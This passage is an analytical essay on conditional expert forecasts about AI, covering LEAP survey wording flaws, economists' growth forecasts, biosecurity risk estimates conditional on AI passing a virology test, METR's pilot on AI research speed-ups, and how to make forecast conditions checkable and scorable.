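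The dates may matter more. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast for 2030 covers the five years up to the beginning of that year. Most of that growth will have happened before AI reaches the level described, so it isn't surprising that the scenario makes little difference. For the 2050 forecast, slow progress until 2030 doesn't rule out rapid progress in the 2030s, and economists who disagree about that would give different forecasts within the same scenario. Some of the 40% in the table for the workforce in 2050 could therefore be disagreement about AI progress after 2030.

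### What LEAP asked and what it reported

The institute had already used these scenarios in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post by Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress.

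Bouchard objected to the omission of the words "best matching". A future can resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without fitting its full description. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI will do everything in the description, and a 13% chance that it will fall short but still come closer to "rapid" than to "moderate". This expert gives a 23% chance that "rapid" will be the best match, but only a 10% chance that the scenario will come true.

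The other objection is that a percentage of panelists is not a probability. A respondent who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 23% despite giving rapid progress no chance.

The forum writer titotal illustrated the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* with an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert sees a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then 23% × 90% plus 77% × 20%, or about 36%.

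An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% probability should give yet another answer if asked what share of panelists will choose "rapid". Suppose 49 of the 57 panelists would choose it if progress was rapid, and 11 if it wasn't. (The post gives 13 at one point, but its results fit 11.) The expected number is then about 20, or 35% of the panel. The institute scores this question by squared error, so an expert who wanted to minimize the expected error should answer 35%. If it used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 11 panelists, or 19%.

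Inferring an expert's own probability of rapid progress from their answer is no easier. If an expert with these expectations about the panel answered 23%, their own probability would be only about 6%. If they instead expected 60% of panelists to choose "rapid" when it was true and 5% when it wasn't, the same answer would imply a probability of about 33%.

Probably few respondents did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the answer should represent. One superforecaster admitted to having misread it. The report also misdescribed the question twice. The main text presented the answer as the chance of rapid progress, and a footnote presented it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". titotal concludes that some respondents probably made the same mistakes, so nobody can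 be sure what the 23% means. If most of them gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original sentence may describe the 23% more accurately than the question's wording does.

The institute accepted both corrections. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy, who discussed the question with titotal, defended asking about the panel. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. Karger added that a stubborn respondent who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what the other experts will say. He also thought the error had little effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

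The answers can be scored, which is an advantage, but an expert who gives the panel a 50% chance of choosing "rapid" may think either that rapid progress is as likely as not or that the panel will choose more or less at random. titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability of each scenario, and then asking them to predict either the panel's most common choice or the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid. The institute could score the predictions about the panel, and readers would learn what the experts think about AI.

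The economics survey adopts part of this. It asks for the probability that a panel of experts will most commonly select each scenario, and tells respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. The answer is a probability, but it concerns which scenario a panel would judge the best match. Karger and colleagues mostly report it as the probability of the scenario itself. Strictly, the economists' 10% is their median probability that a panel would choose "rapid". If they thought such a panel would be wrong one time in ten, an answer of 10% would leave no chance of rapid progress. Most of them presumably trusted the panel more than that, or gave their own probability without thinking about the panel.

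LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the economics survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the economics survey. Yet the growth forecasts for 2030 barely differed. The overall forecast was 2.5% in both surveys, and the forecast if progress is rapid was 3.0% in LEAP's and 3.3% in the economics survey. The overall forecasts alone would not have revealed the difference in opinion about AI, which may reflect a change of mind over the winter or just a different group of economists.

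### What the extra questions cost

The economics survey took respondents eight hours on average. For GDP growth alone, they had to give 16 numbers, eight for each year. Economists and AI experts received $100 an hour for five to ten hours, which is more than most survey budgets allow.

Even with that payment, only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts that Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. AI Impacts got 2,052 responses from the 19,874 people it emailed (about 10%) for its much shorter December 2024 survey. The economists who took part in the longer survey were more junior and more often European than those who didn't, and only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This left the overall growth forecast for 2050 at 2.5%, but lowered the growth forecast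 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. The conditional forecast, which is the reason for running such a survey, therefore depended more on who had time for eight hours of questions.

Long surveys can also make people careless. There is no clear sign of this in the failure rates, if the questions came in the order printed in the appendix. Among the public, 26% failed the 2030 range check for growth, 37% for labour productivity, 33% for the workforce and 36% for wealth. Tired respondents may also copy figures from the screen, which no coherence check would catch. The survey displayed past data beside each question, and Karger and colleagues suspect that this kept some forecasts too close to the historical trend. It also showed respondents LEAP's earlier results for the scenarios, in which experts expected an average of 47.9% of panelists to choose "moderate". The economists gave the moderate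 scenario an average probability of 47.4%.

The scenarios are hard to get right because short ones leave respondents to fill in the details and long ones are difficult to keep in mind. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard also complains that the slow scenario is too ambitious to be the lowest option, since anyone who expects less progress has no lower option to assign probability to.

Descriptions that combine many abilities also produce conditions that some respondents find very unlikely. Somebody who expects AI to master programming by 2030 but expects little progress in household robots might choose "moderate" as the closest match. They then have to forecast growth in a world they doubt will exist, where robots unload any dishwasher in the country as fast as a person. If they forecast for the world they expect instead, their answer rests on a different condition from everyone else's.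 Karger and colleagues also asked about a single, narrower ability: whether a household robot on sale by the end of 2030 will manage at least four out of five listed chores, succeeding more than 99% of the time. This question leaves less room for interpretation, but readers can learn little from it about the rest of the economy.

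## What happens when the condition comes true or never does

Separate answers take more work to collect, but they stay useful for longer. Suppose an expert gives a system a 30% chance of existing by 2040 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Nothing else could cause that catastrophe, so its total probability equals the joint probability, 3%. A laboratory then announces a breakthrough, and the expert raises the 30% to 90%. If the danger estimate stays at 10%, the joint probability rises to 9%. Anyone who has both original answers can calculate this without asking the expert again, and can use a different number if they think 90% is too high.

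Somebody who wrote down only the 3% can't update it, because many pairs of answers produce 3%:

| P(D) before | P(H given D) | Joint before | Joint once P(D) is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 54% |

The merged number goes most badly out of date for an expert who thought the system unlikely but very dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the danger estimate, P(H given D), stays the same after the breakthrough, but the breakthrough may change it. Suppose the expert had two routes to the system in mind. The slow route, in which engineers understand every step, had a 20% chance of producing the system, with a 5% danger. The fast route, in which a huge training run produces something nobody understands, had a 10% chance, with a 20% danger. The joint probability is 1% plus 2%, again 3%. If the breakthrough raises the chance of the fast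 route to 70%, the joint probability becomes 1% plus 14%, or 15%, and P(H given D) rises to about 17%. If it raises the chance of the slow route to 80% instead, the joint probability becomes 4% plus 2%, or 6%, and P(H given D) falls below 7%. The simple answer of 9% is right if both routes become three times as likely.

### A test that AI had already passed

The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in a 2025 study of pandemic risk. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if, in early 2026, an AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The generalist forecasters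 gave similar answers.

Most participants didn't expect an AI to do this until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025.

The participants were therefore wrong about the development question by five years or more, but their answers to the danger question are still usable. If the institute had collected only the 0.3% estimate, nobody could have corrected it for that error. The two medians also give a rough idea of how unexpected the development was, because the overall risk can't be lower than P(D) times 1.5%. A person who gave both medians would have put P(D) for early 2026 at 20% at most.

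The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now that o3 has passed the test. Someone who expected AI to pass in 2033 may have pictured an AI far beyond o3 in every other respect. When o3 passed, that person learned that AI was advancing quickly, but also that a fairly limited model could pass. The second lesson is a reason to lower the 1.5%.

A later survey gives this some support. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the same risk for 2028, but also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. An AI had already passed the test when they answered, yet the median estimate was 0.3%, with the middle half of the answers between 0.005% and 1%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning that AI had helped novices in a laboratory trial less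 than most had expected. Their median estimate was then 0.2%.

These were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result, so the comparison doesn't prove that the 1.5% was too high. To find that out, the institute would have to ask the original 46 experts again. The experts' estimates also depended on safeguards. In another of the original study's scenarios, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, but only 0.4% if AI companies and suppliers of synthetic genetic material adopted safeguards. Anyone using these conditional figures today has to check which safeguards are in place as well as what AI can do.

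### Has AI matched the top researchers?

In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up at least threefold, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", or how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. A model with twice the computing power and algorithms twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase.

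| Median chance of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The 20% and 8% are unconditional forecasts, but they are easy to misread as conditional because METR introduces the survey as asking how likely the speed-up is if AI matches top researchers on various tasks by 2027. The conditional answers depended on the tasks. Both groups thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would give them little new information, since many already expected this by 2027. The surveyed experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

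When both groups assumed that AI would succeed on month-long projects, the gap between the superforecasters and the experts fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Most of their disagreement about the speed-up therefore seems to have been about whether AI would complete such projects. But for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up. The superforecasters' medians for these events were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. All these figures are fragile because there were only 18 participants.

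The RE-Bench condition has probably come true. METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

The condition about month-long projects seems not to have been met. The best public models complete half of the tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person 27 hours, and a month of full-time work is about 170 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that errors in the human completion times could move METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even the upper end of that range, 62 hours, is well short of a month. Models also do worse when a task requires judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none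 of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's measurements greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The two sets of tasks differ, so their results don't have to agree, but neither set of results suggests that AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects.

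Somebody could still dispute this, because the companies have stronger models that they haven't released and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach 170 hours around September 2027, which is in time only if "by 2027" means the end of the year.

### A speed-up without the condition

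Progress may have sped up anyway. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly assisted researchers and did relatively little on its own.

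AI assistants could cause a speed-up without matching top researchers, just as the village could flood without a dam. Multiplying the chance that AI matches top researchers by the chance of a speed-up if it does would leave out this possibility.

METR's estimate doesn't settle the pilot's question, which requires a threefold speed-up for two whole years, measured against 2018 to 2024. The estimate is for one company, compares benchmark scores and uses a later baseline. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027.

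People can dispute whether a condition has been met even when it is defined by a number. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic set for itself as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

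One difficulty is working out how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess as about 80%. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The October figures would then meet the threshold if the whole speed-up counts, but narrowly miss it if only AI's share does. Outsiders can't do much to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

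### Sixty per cent by 2040

Forecasts of AI capabilities can go out of date within months. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carried a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of the panel gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%.

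By November 2026 it had happened. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as thezvi, in *AI #196*, recounts.

The event did happen before 2040, so 60% was not a bad forecast. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The 60% scores 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But according to a summary by Bazir, the panel gave the same event only a 20% chance of happening by 2030, which scores 0.64. The experts were fairly confident that AI would do this eventually, but they expected it to take much longer than it did.

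In spring 2026, AI again progressed faster than the panel expected. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was an hour and a half, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. On March 5 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which looks close to her original forecast, but it had added harder tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable.

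Anyone who multiplies a danger estimate by a P(D) from 2025 is therefore probably using too low a P(D). The danger estimate also needs checking, but a reader can see which of the two numbers has changed.

### Scoring an answer that begins with "if"

A development forecast that has a date can be checked when that date arrives. A danger forecast is harder to check, because the organisers of a forecasting contest usually void a conditional question if its condition fails, which leaves the forecasts unscored. Expert B gave the system only a 9% chance of existing, and so should expect a 91% chance that nobody will ever score the danger estimate of 50%.

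Scoring the joint probability doesn't solve this. Experts A and B both put it at 4.5%, so if nobody builds the system, they get the same excellent score of about 0.002, even though their danger estimates are very different.

If somebody does build it and nothing goes wrong, that single case is only weak evidence for A's 5% over B's 50%. A safe outcome had a 95% chance if A was right and a 50% chance if B was right, so it is less than twice as likely on A's view. The scores make A look far better, at 0.0025 against 0.25 for B. The evidence would be weaker still for the pandemic figures of 0.3% and 1.5% a year, because a single year without an epidemic hardly favours either. Even over a century, they imply averages of only 0.3 and 1.5 epidemics.

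Some questions about danger have no deadline, so an answer of 0% can never be declared right. The AI Impacts question about HLMI is one example. And if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to confirm that the pessimists were right.

Researchers can instead check whether people who forecast well on other questions see less danger. Parry and colleagues ranked their respondents by accuracy on 12 questions with known outcomes. The most accurate fifth, 15 people, gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. But skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting disasters that almost never happen.

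### What makes a condition checkable

The virology condition was easy to check because it named a test and a score to beat, so SecureBio could run the test and compare the results. To check a condition about "month-long research projects" the same way, somebody would have to specify in advance the projects, the human competitors, the number of attempts, the budget, who judges the results, and by what date. If the evidence is inside a company, the judge would also need access to it and permission to publish enough for others to check the verdict.

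The outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the condition. METR's definition of effective compute relies on what a hypothetical panel of experts would conclude about the economic value of different models. Unless someone convenes a real panel, two forecasters could still disagree in 2029 about whether a threefold speed-up had happened.

A condition should also specify how much of the work AI has to do. The forecasting site Metaculus (2024) has a question about the Millennium Prize Problems that requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. As of June 2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Claude's work with Alpöge clearly satisfies LEAP's wording, which accepts substantial help. On Metaculus, forecasters could dispute whether the same proof was produced "independently".

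The precise conditions that are easiest to check may not be the ones that matter. Participants in the METR pilot expected AI to beat people on RE-Bench and thought that doing so would change little. A survey can cover both kinds of condition by asking how likely AI is to pass a named test by a given date, how likely a system that passes is to outperform researchers in real work, and how likely a catastrophe is if it does outperform them. When the test result comes in, the survey's organizers can score the first answer and ask the other two questions again.
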